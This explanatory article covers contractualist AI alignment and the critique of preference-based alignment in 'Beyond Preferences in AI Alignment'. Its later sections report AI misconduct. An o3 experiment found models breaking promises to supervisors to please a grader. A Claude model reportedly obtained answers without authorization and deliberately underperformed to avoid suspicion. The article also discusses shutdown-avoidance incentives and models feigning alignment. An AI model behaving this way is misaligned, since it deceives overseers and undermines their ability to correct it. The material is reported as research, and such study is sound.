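# Contractualist AI alignment: aligning AI systems to standards agreed among the people they affect

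## Why the paper rejects preferences as a model of values and of rationality

Contractualist AI alignment is the proposal that an AI system should follow standards that the people it affects have agreed on, or would agree on under fair conditions. "Alignment" here means getting an AI system to act reliably in accordance with human values. "Contractualism" is the view in moral and political philosophy that fair agreement is what justifies a norm. The proposal competes with the more familiar idea that an AI system should learn what people prefer and satisfy those preferences as far as it can.

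The main statement of the contractualist position is *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan of MIT, Micah Carroll of Berkeley, Matija Franklin of University College London and Hal Ashton of Cambridge. Zhi-Xuan had already outlined the idea in a 2022 talk in Singapore, describing many AI systems in many roles, each held to norms that people decide on together. The paper begins with a long critique of preferences before setting out this idea. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it as a critical review and research agenda that argues briefly on many topics and does not aim at a decisive argument for any one thesis.

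### Four theses about preferences

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. Economists represent a person's preferences with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. When an act's outcome is uncertain, they calculate its expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For example, an act with a 50% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 50% chance of one worth 0 has an expected utility of 5. According to expected utility theory, a rational agent always picks the act with the highest expected utility.

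The theory is supported by a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944. It shows that an agent whose preferences obey four axioms acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. One of the axioms, completeness, requires that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or considers them equally good.

Machine learning adopted much of this apparatus. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, people pick the better of two outputs from a model. From many such comparisons, engineers fit a reward model, which gives any new output a score that plays the role of utility. They train the chatbot to produce outputs that score well.

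Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the name preferentism for a cluster of four theses behind work of this kind:

1. People act, at least roughly, to maximize the satisfaction of their preferences, and a utility function can represent those preferences.
2. Rational agents maximize expected utility, and engineers should design and analyze AI systems by that standard.
3. To align an AI system with one person is to make it satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
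4. To align an AI system with many people is to make it satisfy their aggregate preferences as far as possible.

A researcher can hold some of these without the others, though most approaches assume at least two.

The most systematic count of how alignment research treats values comes from Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They took four heavily cited papers on training models with human feedback, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 in which value alignment was a central concern. Two annotators read each paper and answered a fixed list of questions about it. They found no definition or description of values in 79% of the papers. Preferences stood in for values in 82%, while 9% started from principles instead. Utility maximization was used, openly or implicitly, in 87%.

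These figures should be discounted somewhat, because the sample favors the result. Papers that cite the founding work on human feedback are likely to use human feedback, and Smart and colleagues name the critique of preferentism as one of their own starting points. They report overall agreement between annotators of around 85%, but their figures for individual questions average nearer 70%. Agreement was better on the questions about preferences (85.5%) and utility maximization (84.2%) than on whether a paper defines values (75.1%). The count is therefore good evidence about one large research tradition up to 2024, and weaker evidence about the whole field. More recently, Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, finds that alignment strategies still tend to treat preferences as concrete manifestations of values.

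### What a record of choices leaves out

Nobody who infers preferences from behavior believes that people always choose what is best for them. The usual remedy is to add noise. In the most common model, Boltzmann rationality, the probability that a person chooses option c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the option and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Take two options whose utilities differ by one unit. With β at 0 the person chooses at random. With β at 1 the person picks the better option about 73% of the time, and with β at 5 more than 99% of the time. Researchers run the formula backwards: from how often people choose one thing over another, they estimate how far apart the utilities lie. RLHF gets from comparisons to reward scores in the same way.

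The formula models every mistake as a random choice of a worse option, with the worst options chosen least often. Real mistakes are more systematic. People respond to the wording of a choice, weigh losses more heavily than gains, anchor on irrelevant figures and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. If a patient accepts an operation described by its survival rate but refuses the same operation described by its death rate, the formula can represent the difference only as chance or as two utilities for the same outcome.

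Adding a list of known biases to the model helps only with those biases. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann pointed out in 2018 a problem with learning the biases from data together with the preferences. The same behavior fits a person who pursues certain goals well and a person who has the opposite goals and consistently acts against them, and preferring simpler explanations does not settle which is right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend starting instead from resource rationality, the idea that many errors come from a sensible use of limited time and attention, as when habit saves a person the effort of planning. This assumption limits which errors a model should expect, so the person's behavior provides some evidence of their goals. A preferentist could accept all of this, since it improves the model of error but still represents the person's goals with a utility function.

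Values with no common scale, which philosophers call incommensurable, are harder to accommodate. The paper's example is a person who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security and no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option without considering them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary abroad would make the person prefer to emigrate, and it may well not. The person's preferences are then incomplete, meaning that some pairs of options are unranked. A utility function can't represent an unranked pair because it assigns each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

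Whether the person eventually goes or stays, the choice does not reveal a preference, because the person makes it without ranking the options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point to experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete. They conclude that a utility function at best approximates what someone prefers.

Reward functions, the form that utility usually takes in machine learning, have a further limitation. They score each moment separately and add up the scores:

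U(ξ) = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

Here ξ is a whole course of events, s is the state of the world at each step and a is the action taken. Keeping a promise adds no utility under this scheme unless the description of the present state includes the promise. Engineers can avoid this limit by assigning utility to entire histories, but then they can infer very little from behavior. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, the purchases are consistent with liking apples better, but also with assigning a utility of one to exactly that sequence of purchases and zero to everything else.

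A more general objection underlies these technical ones, which is that a preference ranks options without recording why someone ranks them that way. Two users may both prefer the first of two answers from a chatbot, one because it is shorter and the other because it is franker. Their next choices may well differ, and a system that recorded only the ranking could not predict this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences out of reasons, and that these reasons draw on what philosophers call thick concepts, such as beauty, humor, health and helpfulness, which both describe and evaluate a thing. Applying these concepts takes some reasoning. To judge whether an act was helpful, for example, one has to estimate what the other person was trying to do and whether the act advanced it.

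The paper's alternative is a three-stage model of human decisions called Evaluate, Commensurate, then Decide. The person in the emigration case would first evaluate each country separately for political freedom, material security and whatever else matters, using a different procedure for each value. The person would then try to commensurate these evaluations, which means weighing them against each other in the context at hand. This may produce a ranking, perhaps because the person will not go below some minimum of security, or it may leave the options unranked. Finally, the person decides using whatever ranking results, even if it is incomplete.

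Existing techniques could implement the scheme. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, for example, a system keeps a separate score for each value, and another rule can give one value absolute priority or keep another within a fixed range. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer the model as a description of people, but they do not claim that every decision passes through all three stages, since people can act from habits formed by earlier weighing. They do not test the model against data. Unlike the noisy-choice formula, it can represent unranked options and the reasons behind a choice.

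### The money pump

One can accept all this about people and still hold that a rational agent *ought* to maximize expected utility. Many alignment researchers have reasoned that a sufficiently intelligent machine will remove its own inconsistencies, because they leave it worse off, and so alignment must mean aligning a utility maximizer.

Money-pump arguments are the reason to think inconsistencies are expensive. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defines such an argument as one describing a situation in which an otherwise rational agent who violates some requirement ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, although it knew in advance what choices it would face. To construct such a situation for incomplete preferences, let A be a job in the secure country, A+ the same job with a slightly higher salary, and B a life in the poor democracy. The agent prefers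 A+ to A and does not rank B against either.

- The agent holds A+. Someone offers B in exchange. The agent has no preference against the trade, so it may accept.
- The agent now holds B. Someone offers A. Again it has no preference against the trade, and again it may accept.

The agent starts with A+ and ends with A, which it likes less, without acting against a preference at any step. Gustafsson argues from cases like this that rational preferences must be complete. He then uses completeness to derive the other axioms, so much of his case for them depends on this one result.

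The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that an agent can follow a rule of never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has given up A+ for B will refuse A. It ends up with A+ or B, and it ranks neither below the other, so the pump fails. Sami Petersen worked out a formal rule with the same aim for sequences of choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues infer from these replies that rationality does not require completeness. This inference is their own, since Thornley asked only how advanced AI systems will behave and took no position on what rationality requires.

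Much depends on whether an agent may let its past affect its choices. Under Thornley's rule, whether an agent that holds B will accept A depends on whether it once gave up A+. Gustafsson's argument relies on the principle that only the options still ahead should count, which rules this out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard the rule's success as a reason to doubt the principle, but others would fault the rule for violating it.

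They add that many decision theorists already accept incomplete preferences as rational, but the question remains open. In the peer-reviewed article *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody takes it that incomplete preferences alone make agents vulnerable to money pumps. He also argues that any plausible decision theory for such agents will violate transitivity (if X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X beats Z) once it includes the modest principle that one should not prefer an option to an alternative that never does worse.

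There are other arguments against expected utility theory besides the money pump. For a large class of utility functions, no agent can compute the choices that the axioms require in a reasonable time, so even a very capable machine might do better with approximations. The theory also predicts little by itself, because any behavior fits some utility function, even doing nothing. Finally, it doesn't cover which preferences are worth having. An agent can use it to pursue its ends, but not to decide how much an animal's life matters or when a democracy may give up equality for efficiency.

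### Preferences that are complete only within a context

If completeness is optional, engineers may build systems without it, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give two reasons they might want to. First, such systems may be more faithful to the user. A system that ranks every career its user could follow will tend to push the user toward the top one, even though the user has formed no view. Second, they may be safer, because for a wide range of utility functions, a capable maximizer gains by acquiring power and preventing its own shutdown.

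An ordinary tool, such as a route planner, can search extensively for a route without having any preference about which route it finds or whether anyone uses it tomorrow, because it represents nothing beyond the task. A general-purpose assistant can represent itself, its user and the wider world, so its designers would have to produce the same indifference by other means.

Suppose an assistant's reward depends on the context, meaning the instruction currently in force. If it adds up rewards over time, it will favor contexts that yield more reward, and it may talk its user into easier requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest preferences that are complete only within a context. The assistant would rank all courses of events in which the same contexts take effect at the same times, but would not rank courses of events with different schedules of contexts against each other. It would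 then do its best at whatever it is instructed to do, with no motive to change the schedule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adapt the idea from Thornley's work on shutdown, in which an agent has no preference between a longer run and a shorter one and so no reason to interfere with the off switch. They concede that it remains unclear how to build this at scale.

The day after Zhi-Xuan announced the preprint, the alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen raised an objection on social media. The exchange is preserved in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, a page of his notes. His example has three possible outcomes, L, U and S. L and U belong to one context, and the agent prefers L to U. S belongs to another context (in Gillen's version, the agent has been shut down), and the agent does not rank it against L or U. The agent first learns whether it has been lucky, which has a probability of 90%, or unlucky. It can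 then switch to S. If it does not switch, it gets L if it was lucky and U if it was unlucky.

| Policy | L | U | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch half the time, whatever the luck | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Always switch after bad luck, and 44.4% of the time after good luck | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The chance of S is the same under both policies, but the policy in the lower row moves five percentage points from U to L, which the agent prefers. An agent that can commit itself in advance therefore has reason to adopt that policy, which means steering between contexts according to the news. The agent's preference for L over U is enough to bring back the motive that the design was meant to remove.

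Zhi-Xuan had objected to an earlier form of the argument, in which an agent fills the gaps in its preferences by fixing the probabilities of its own future choices. Zhi-Xuan replied that an agent can simply plan to end up with A+ or B, without assigning probabilities to its decisions. Posting as Xuan, Zhi-Xuan had also questioned a related argument that treats the agent's conflicting preferences as parties who can strike a bargain. If two people are dying on a desert island, and a boat may come that can save only one of them, presumably neither would agree to a contract under which only the other is rescued. In a further comment, Zhi-Xuan accepted that the argument for completing one's preferences holds under certain assumptions about the environment, but stressed that many choices between incommensurable options are irreversible.

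None of this answers the objection from the lottery in the table. Zhi-Xuan came closer to conceding the point than rebutting it, promising to think about it and remarking that Thornley discusses similar cases and acknowledges them as a limitation of his proposal.

Gillen also withdrew his complaint that the paper wrongly presents Petersen's rule as a formal version of Thornley's, when the two behave differently. He said that he had misread a comment of Thornley's. The lottery does not depend on that complaint. Separately, he thinks that goals that vary with context are unstable in capable systems. For example, a person who doesn't care about money on Tuesdays, and so ignores free money that day, will be annoyed on Wednesday and try to change. Gillen admits that he does not know how strong this pressure to change is, and one commenter replied that a system can be very good at pursuing goals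 without tending to pursue a single goal with full force.

Still, Gillen told Zhi-Xuan that the paper was good overall and that the arguments he had looked at outside its section on expected utility theory seemed strong. He also favors another approach that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, which is to use separate systems that each have a bounded task.

If Gillen is right and the defense of incomplete preferences fails along with the design, developers of a general assistant would lose one way to keep it from steering its user. They would also have more reason to expect capable systems to behave like utility maximizers. Harsanyi's theorem, the standard formal argument for preference aggregation, assumes that the AI system obeys the axioms, and that premise would look stronger. But the theorem also assumes that every person whose preferences are aggregated obeys them, and the emigration case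 is evidence against this even if AI systems do.

The paper later concludes that an AI system should follow the standards of its role and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. These conclusions rest mostly on other premises: people's preferences change over time, vary with context and derive from reasons, and people's interests and values diverge. A successful money-pump argument would not refute these premises. It also would not settle which preferences an AI system ought to serve, because an agent with harmful aims can satisfy every axiom.

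## Aligning an AI system to the standards of its role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that, for small, bounded jobs, aligning an AI system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences. People who buy groceries or plan a trip usually know how they want to trade quality against cost, and a system that learns to rate the options with a single score can serve them well. But someone who works with the same assistant for years will want different and conflicting things over that time, and the assistant needs some way of telling which to act on.

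### Which preferences to satisfy

Preferences can change through learning, as when a patient stops wanting a medicine after finding out that it does not work. People also adapt their preferences to what is available to them, as the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum pointed out. Preferences drift too, and people sometimes change them on purpose, for instance by practicing an art form to appreciate it better.

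There is extensive evidence that people's preferences change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review findings that people who plan to wait for a later reward often switch to the immediate one when the time comes, even though the rewards are the same. After making a choice, people also tend to value the option they took more and the one they turned down less, most often when their first preference was weak or uncertain. Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems now help shape preferences too. They cite an experiment in which simple automated agents encouraged cooperation between selected pairs of people in a network, and overall cooperation rose. This result shows a change in behavior, but not whether the participants came to value cooperation more.

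The usual fix is to aim at informed preferences, meaning what the person would want with better information or after more thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this works for changes that come from learning and reflection, because the later preference then has a claim to be better. It doesn't help with other changes, since a gambler whose wants have adapted to the casino, for example, is no better informed than before. Serving whatever the person wants at the moment isn't safe either, because a system built to do that may shift the person's preferences in undesirable ways. Some philosophers would treat a person's past, present and future selves as separate parties and weigh their preferences against each other, but then someone has to choose the weights, and the approach ignores that these selves are one person living one life.

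Suppose a user has a place at medical school and an offer from an orchestra, and cannot rank the two. An assistant that tries to satisfy her present preferences has no basis for recommending either. Giving her more information might settle the matter, for example if she did not know how long medical training takes. But she may know both lives quite well and still find each better in its own way. If the findings about choice apply to careers, she will probably come to value whichever one she takes, so a system judged by her later satisfaction could push her into either and still score well.

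Her parents may want her to become a doctor. Whether their wish should count depends on whether she shares their hopes or is afraid of making them angry, and she might rank her options the same way in both cases. Engineers can build a model in which her utility depends partly on her parents' utility, but they can't tell from the model whether that influence is good.

Many users may make choices that don't fit standard models of rational preference. Li cites experiments by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half of the participants did so.

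Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that something other than preference has to determine what counts as helping her. A preferentist could answer with a better rule for picking out the preferences that matter, but the rule would then decide this, and it is not one of her preferences. Kanwal and Tran, for example, keep preferences at the center and treat alignment as the control of how preferences develop. Yet they require that this development stay coherent, survive the person's reflection, rest on good evidence and be free of manipulation. Those requirements are standards of good influence, and nobody could derive them from a record of what people want.

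The philosopher Iason Gabriel proposed in 2020 that an AI system should do what it morally ought to do, as defined by the individual or society. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find this too abstract to build and suggest a narrower target, the standards of the system's role, meaning the norms and criteria for acting well in that role. For a self-driving car, most of these standards are already written down. The car should obey the rules of the road and follow the passenger's wishes only within them, so the passenger can choose the destination but cannot have the car run a red light.

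Roles that seem similar can have different standards. In Li's example of a hospital, nurses may learn to focus on holistic care and on speaking up for the patient, while physicians focus on accurate diagnosis and treatment. A developer who trained a system on the pooled judgments of both groups could produce one that suits neither.

### What annotators judge

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already train language models on role standards but describe the work differently. When Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3 in 2022, they wrote that it aligned the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people". These people were annotators whom OpenAI paid to compare answers, not users choosing answers for themselves. The developers asked them whether an answer was helpful, truthful or harmless, and an annotator who enjoys a cruel joke can still mark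 it as harmful.

On this reading, the aim is to align the system to a standard, and the annotators' choices are evidence about that standard. Evidence can mislead, so a developer has reason to ask whether the annotators are good judges of harm, which would make little sense if the aim were to satisfy them. The reading also explains why a reward model learned from one kind of judgment does not carry over to everything else in a user's life. Annotators who rate how well an answer follows instructions are judging one kind of goodness, and their ratings reveal little about what would be good for the user as a whole.

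A judgment about how assistants should behave is also a preference, in the thin sense of a ranking, but it is about assistants instead of outcomes. The same person's judgment about assistants and preference about outcomes can differ, as with the cruel joke, and a developer then has to decide which to train on.

This reading fits some kinds of training better than others. In an earlier forum comment, Zhi-Xuan, posting as Xuan, suspected that RLHF collects judgments on a single scale of goodness, and that this might explain why trained models produce less varied text. Zhi-Xuan suggested asking separately whether a text is interesting, helpful or accurate. When annotators only pick the better of two answers, it is hard to tell which standard their choices are evidence for. The paper's account is therefore partly a description of what developers do and partly advice on how to do it better.

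### The ideal of a good assistant

AI assistants have no equivalent of the rules of the road. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer four qualities of a good assistant, but only as suggestions, because they think society will have to decide what the standards should be.

A good assistant is uncertain about what the user wants, and it does not infer what she wants from a career from her taste in holidays. It accepts that some choices are hard. For the user choosing between medicine and music, it would lay out what each life involves and help her see what she cares about, without pretending to know which is better. It respects her values, which may take priority over what she asks for in the moment, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. It also considers other people. If she asked for help hurting someone out of anger, it might try to dissuade her, and it might refuse to do direct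 harm.

The assistant still has to learn what each user prefers, but it treats those preferences as information for doing its job. Training can still rely on people judging examples of good and bad assistance. Another method is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers against written principles and then trains on the revisions.

The marks are less definite than they look. Putting a user's values ahead of her requests can become paternalism, and the paper does not give a rule for when to stop. It also says that values should change only in "normatively acceptable" ways, which brings back the problem of telling good changes from bad ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that this problem has no obvious solution. Banning all influence would not work. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools teach tolerance, health services try to reduce the desire to smoke, and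 any design makes some actions easier than others. The ideal still rules out certain behavior without a complete theory. For example, an assistant that hides the drawbacks of medical school to get the user to choose it has acted badly, whatever she later prefers.

### Rules written for people

A commenter on the online transcript of Zhi-Xuan's 2022 talk objected that human rules work only among humans. The commenter argued that people wrote these rules for beings with human habits, morals and limitations, and that the rules would fail in a society of octopuses even if the octopuses studied people carefully. As a tentative example, the commenter suggested that lobbying norms may assume a certain balance between people's ability to persuade and their ability to resist persuasion, which AI systems could upset.

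Zhi-Xuan, again as Xuan, thought that the objection applies strongly only once AI systems run most of the economy. Until then, they will mostly help people with existing tasks, where existing laws and norms can be used or extended. There would be time to adjust these if the transition is gradual, which Zhi-Xuan called "a big 'if'". In a later interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Beyond Preference Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan expected it to take a decade or two before AI could automate 50 to 80% of the existing industrial economy. If that happens much sooner, this reply to the objection is far weaker.

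Legal scholarship offers a reply that depends less on timing. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026) argues that the concerns behind alignment are closely related, and at times identical, to problems that law has dealt with for centuries, both among people and in their use of earlier technologies. A system could then learn from statutes and court decisions as worked examples. The comparison with earlier technologies is limited, because a person, rather than the car or printing press, had to interpret the rules and could be punished for getting them wrong.

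The commenter also worried about how AI systems would interpret norms. A system that reads them literally will practice "blind rules-lawyering", whereas things go well because good people apply norms with broad understanding. For example, a self-driving car fails at its job if it will not cross a solid line to get around a fallen tree, even though it is following the rule.

Zhi-Xuan agreed that literal reading is not enough. A system should assign probabilities to several interpretations of a norm and allow for unwritten terms. When the interpretations conflict in a particular case, it can ask people before acting. Zhi-Xuan expected nearly every role to carry unwritten limits on seeking power, which a system could learn from people's behavior and judgments. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes a similar research direction, in which developers adapt methods of legal interpretation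 to guide how AI systems reason.

The commenter's stronger objection, which these proposals do not fully answer, was that learning the spirit of the law takes basically the same computations as learning human values. If so, role standards do not make the learning problem much easier. Zhi-Xuan replied that a system can learn the implied terms of its role without learning everybody's preferences. That seems right for the car, which needs to learn what road markings are for but little about its passenger's hopes. Role standards reduce what a general assistant has to learn by less, but it would still use what it learns to interpret its duties rather than set out to bring about whatever it thinks people value.

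A system that has goals of its own may still look for gaps in the standards of its role. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes the concern that such a system, when rules block its first plan, will turn to the nearest plan they do not block. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* argues that AI systems with duty-based moralities, including contractualist ones, might pose safety risks even if their training is not faulty. It holds that safety should come before moral alignment where the two differ. Role standards can put safety first if people include limits on power and a duty to accept correction in every role, but the idea of a role does not guarantee that they will.

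### Learning the grader instead of the standard

Another commenter on the talk thought that a good target is of little use if a capable model only pretends to adopt it and behaves well until it is powerful enough to do otherwise. Zhi-Xuan replied that the talk was about choosing the right target, which researchers call outer alignment, and that getting a system to adopt the target, called inner alignment, was still important. Zhi-Xuan worried about inner alignment less than most, being optimistic about systems that plan with explicit, readable models of the world, but acknowledged that this was a minority view. Leading developers have since relied on reinforcement learning with large neural networks, and that optimism does not apply to those systems.

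An experiment on OpenAI's o3 model shows what can go wrong. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader that scores the model's work rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

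| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Keeping one's word to a supervisor is a plausible standard for an assistant, and the late version kept it mostly when it believed the grader would approve. These versions had no safety training, so the figures do not show how often a model on sale would behave this way. Højmark and colleagues also found that the tendency to side with the grader grew on average across 14 coding evaluations, though its strength varied between evaluations.

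The result bears on the paper's account of RLHF. If annotators' choices are evidence about a standard, a model can learn the standard from them, but it can also learn to predict the annotators. As long as the annotators judge correctly, both models give the same answers and earn the same reward, so training does not penalize the model that only predicts the annotators. Højmark and colleagues doubt that a wider range of training examples would be enough to separate the two, because a model that predicts its grader well will score well on the new examples too. Zhi-Xuan's division of the problem is therefore fair, but the claim that existing methods in effect align systems with role norms describes what developers ask annotators and does not establish what the model learns. Developers still need a standard, because without one they could not say that breaking the promise was a failure.

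### Agents with more than one role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' 2024 description of AI systems is out of date. They wrote that most existing systems are best thought of as tools, and they treated general assistants as something companies were keen to develop. Developers now offer agents that work across many tasks for long stretches, and some of these, unlike a route planner, take account of their own situation. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, which describes a model that gained unauthorized access to a task's correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

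"Assistant" probably no longer names a single role for such systems. The same agent may tutor a child and later negotiate a lease. A good tutor often withholds the answer, while someone who asks for a fact at work wants it at once. In a related criticism, Iason Gabriel and Keeling argue in *A Matter of Principle* that the formula "helpful, honest and harmless" gives too little guidance to AI systems that work in various domains and deal with several parties.

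The role-based view can accommodate this if standards come in layers. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Zhi-Xuan described a minimal morality that any system must meet before society would allow it to operate. The norms of the tutor or the negotiator would apply on top of it, depending on the task. But somebody has to decide which role applies, and an agent that decides for itself may favor the less demanding role. The lease raises a different problem, because the tenant may want the agent to conceal a defect in the old apartment or bluff about a rival offer, and the landlord, who never chose to deal with an AI system, also has a stake in how honest it is.

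## Why the standards should be agreed among those affected

Letting the agent bluff helps the tenant and hurts the landlord. Whoever writes the standard for negotiating agents has to settle conflicts like this among everyone the agents deal with. The traditional answer is aggregation, which combines all these people's preferences into one score for the AI system to maximize.

### The case for adding up preferences

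Utilitarians favor aggregation on moral grounds, but alignment researchers more often appeal to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It has four assumptions:

1. The AI system obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. Every person does so too, and so has a utility function.
3. People agree on how likely each outcome is.
4. If everyone prefers one prospect to another, the AI system prefers it as well.

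It follows, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, that the AI system's utility function must be a weighted sum of everyone's:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here x is an outcome, U₁ is the first person's utility function, and w₁ is that person's weight, which is the same for every outcome.

If two prospects give everyone the same utilities, the system has to rate them equally (this extends the fourth assumption to ties), so its score can depend only on people's utilities. Suppose x gives Ann 10 and Ben 0, while y gives Ann 0 and Ben 10. A coin toss between x and y is worth 5 to each of them, and because the system also follows expected utility, it must score the toss exactly halfway between its scores for x and y. A score that behaves this way for every gamble has to be a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choices.

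The theorem is powerful because the fourth assumption is so weak. But one awkward consequence is that if the system rates x and y equally, it must rate the coin toss the same, even though only the toss gives Ann and Ben an equal chance. Some philosophers think fairness can require a lottery. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on algorithmic decisions, argues for randomness, drawing on John Broome's view that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength.

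The theorem also does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining someone who chooses for society behind a "veil of ignorance", with the same chance of turning out to be any of its members. If this person is neutral about risk, the best choice is the one with the highest average utility. John Rawls used a similar device but thought that people choosing in a fair position would accept economic inequalities only if these most benefited the least advantaged, a condition that *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* applies to AI.

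*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 participants, some of whom chose a principle for an AI system without knowing their own position. These participants more often chose principles that put the worst-off first, and more often endorsed that choice on reflection. Weidinger and colleagues found that concern for fairness explained the pattern and attitudes to risk did not, so it doesn't seem to be the result of caution, as a defender of Harsanyi might suggest. People's choices can't show which weights are right, but they make it harder to claim that anyone behind the veil would pick equal weights.

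### Four objections to the sum

Suppose a town of 100 people is deciding whether a navigation system may route through traffic down a residential street. Sixty drivers would gain 3 units of utility each, and 40 residents would lose 4 each. The change in total utility is 60 × 3 − 40 × 4 = 20, so a system that maximizes the total would route traffic down the street.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues first object that the units may not be comparable. A utility function inferred from someone's choices has no fixed scale, because doubling every number in it predicts the same choices. If the residents' losses are really 8 each, the total becomes −140 and the street stays quiet. Nobody can tell from the choices alone which scale is right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that some comparisons are reasonable, such as counting one person's severe illness for more than another's inconvenience in wearing a mask.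 But such comparisons are moral judgments, and they need a defense that utility theory doesn't supply.

Their second objection is that the data developers collect often do not measure welfare. If developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that can write out copyrighted short stories, most may say yes, but this would not show whether the copying is acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving copyright holders a veto over what the majority wants. For judgments of harm, developers might give priority to annotators from the groups most at risk, who also tend to know more about the harm.

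Developers also don't calculate Harsanyi's sum in practice. Researchers showed in 2024 that RLHF with many annotators is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, under which an option earns points according to how highly each voter ranks it. With two options, the majority wins. If each resident lost 5 instead of 4, the sum would be negative (180 − 200 = −20), but the drivers would still win the vote by 60 to 40.

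The other two objections concern a single powerful system that tries to maximize the preferences of all humanity. First, it would face the difficulties of central planning, since it would have to infer billions of people's preferences and coordinate production to suit them. Markets can sometimes do this with exponentially less computation. Second, no developer with a realistic chance of building an impartial planner has an incentive to do so. Even companies with a public mission need investors and answer to the governments of the countries they are based in. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect that such a project would more likely impose its creators' values on everyone else.

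An aggregationist has a good reply to the argument about computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish the procedure a system follows from the standard that makes an outcome right. A utilitarian can accept that distinction, keep total welfare as the standard, and recommend markets, rights and even the copyright veto as ways to increase it. The objection about incentives is harder to answer this way, because it concerns who would control the planner. Still, it is a reason not to build a planner and does not show that total welfare is the wrong measure of success. The more fundamental disagreement is over whether the drivers' total gain could justify the traffic to a resident who bears the loss.

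### Agreement instead of a total

Under the contractualist alternative, people negotiate the standards for each kind of AI system, either while developers are designing it or in advance for a whole class of systems. They need to agree only on requirements for how the system should behave, not on every detail of its training.

In the town, the 40 residents would refuse the plan as it stands, but the drivers could offer to pay for the use of the street. Assume that money can transfer utility at a constant rate. If each driver gives up 2.8 units of utility, the residents receive 168 between them, or 4.2 each. Everyone then ends up 0.2 better off than before, so both groups can accept the plan. The total gain is 20 with or without the payment, so a rule that considers only the total would have allowed the traffic without it.

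Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the main benefits of this approach are practical. It doesn't depend on anyone being unusually benevolent, because largely self-interested parties can gain from the agreement, and good institutions deter them from breaking it. An AI system also has less to learn, since it needs to know the rules of its role rather than everyone's preferences. Ordinary people can join a debate about such rules more easily than one about how to weight utilities.

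They also argue on moral grounds that standards get their authority from fair agreement, so nobody first has to establish whose values are correct. People who value different things may agree on such standards, though they are unlikely ever to agree on a single scale for ranking all consequences.

Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling reached a similar position in 2025, starting from the need to justify AI systems to the people they affect. They argue that neither following human intentions nor being "helpful, honest and harmless" meets this need, especially in societies where people hold different beliefs about value. They would instead align AI systems with whatever principles a fair process produces. Gabriel had already argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection,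 rather than to identify the true moral principles.

This approach explains the problem with the lease. An agent that bluffs exactly as the tenant intends is aligned with the tenant, but on Gabriel and Keeling's account it may still be misaligned if no principle from a fair process would permit the bluff.

### Mutual benefit and reasonable rejection

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "contractualist" broadly, to cover theories that disagree about what makes an agreement fair. David Gauthier and Ken Binmore treat morality as a bargain for mutual benefit, in which each party must do better than it would from a fair starting position without the deal. Philosophers often call this view contractarianism. T. M. Scanlon asks instead whether anyone could reasonably reject the principles that permit an act, assuming everyone wants principles that others could also accept. Rawls's later work adds the idea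 of public reason, which requires citizens to justify basic political arrangements on grounds that people of different religions and philosophies can share.

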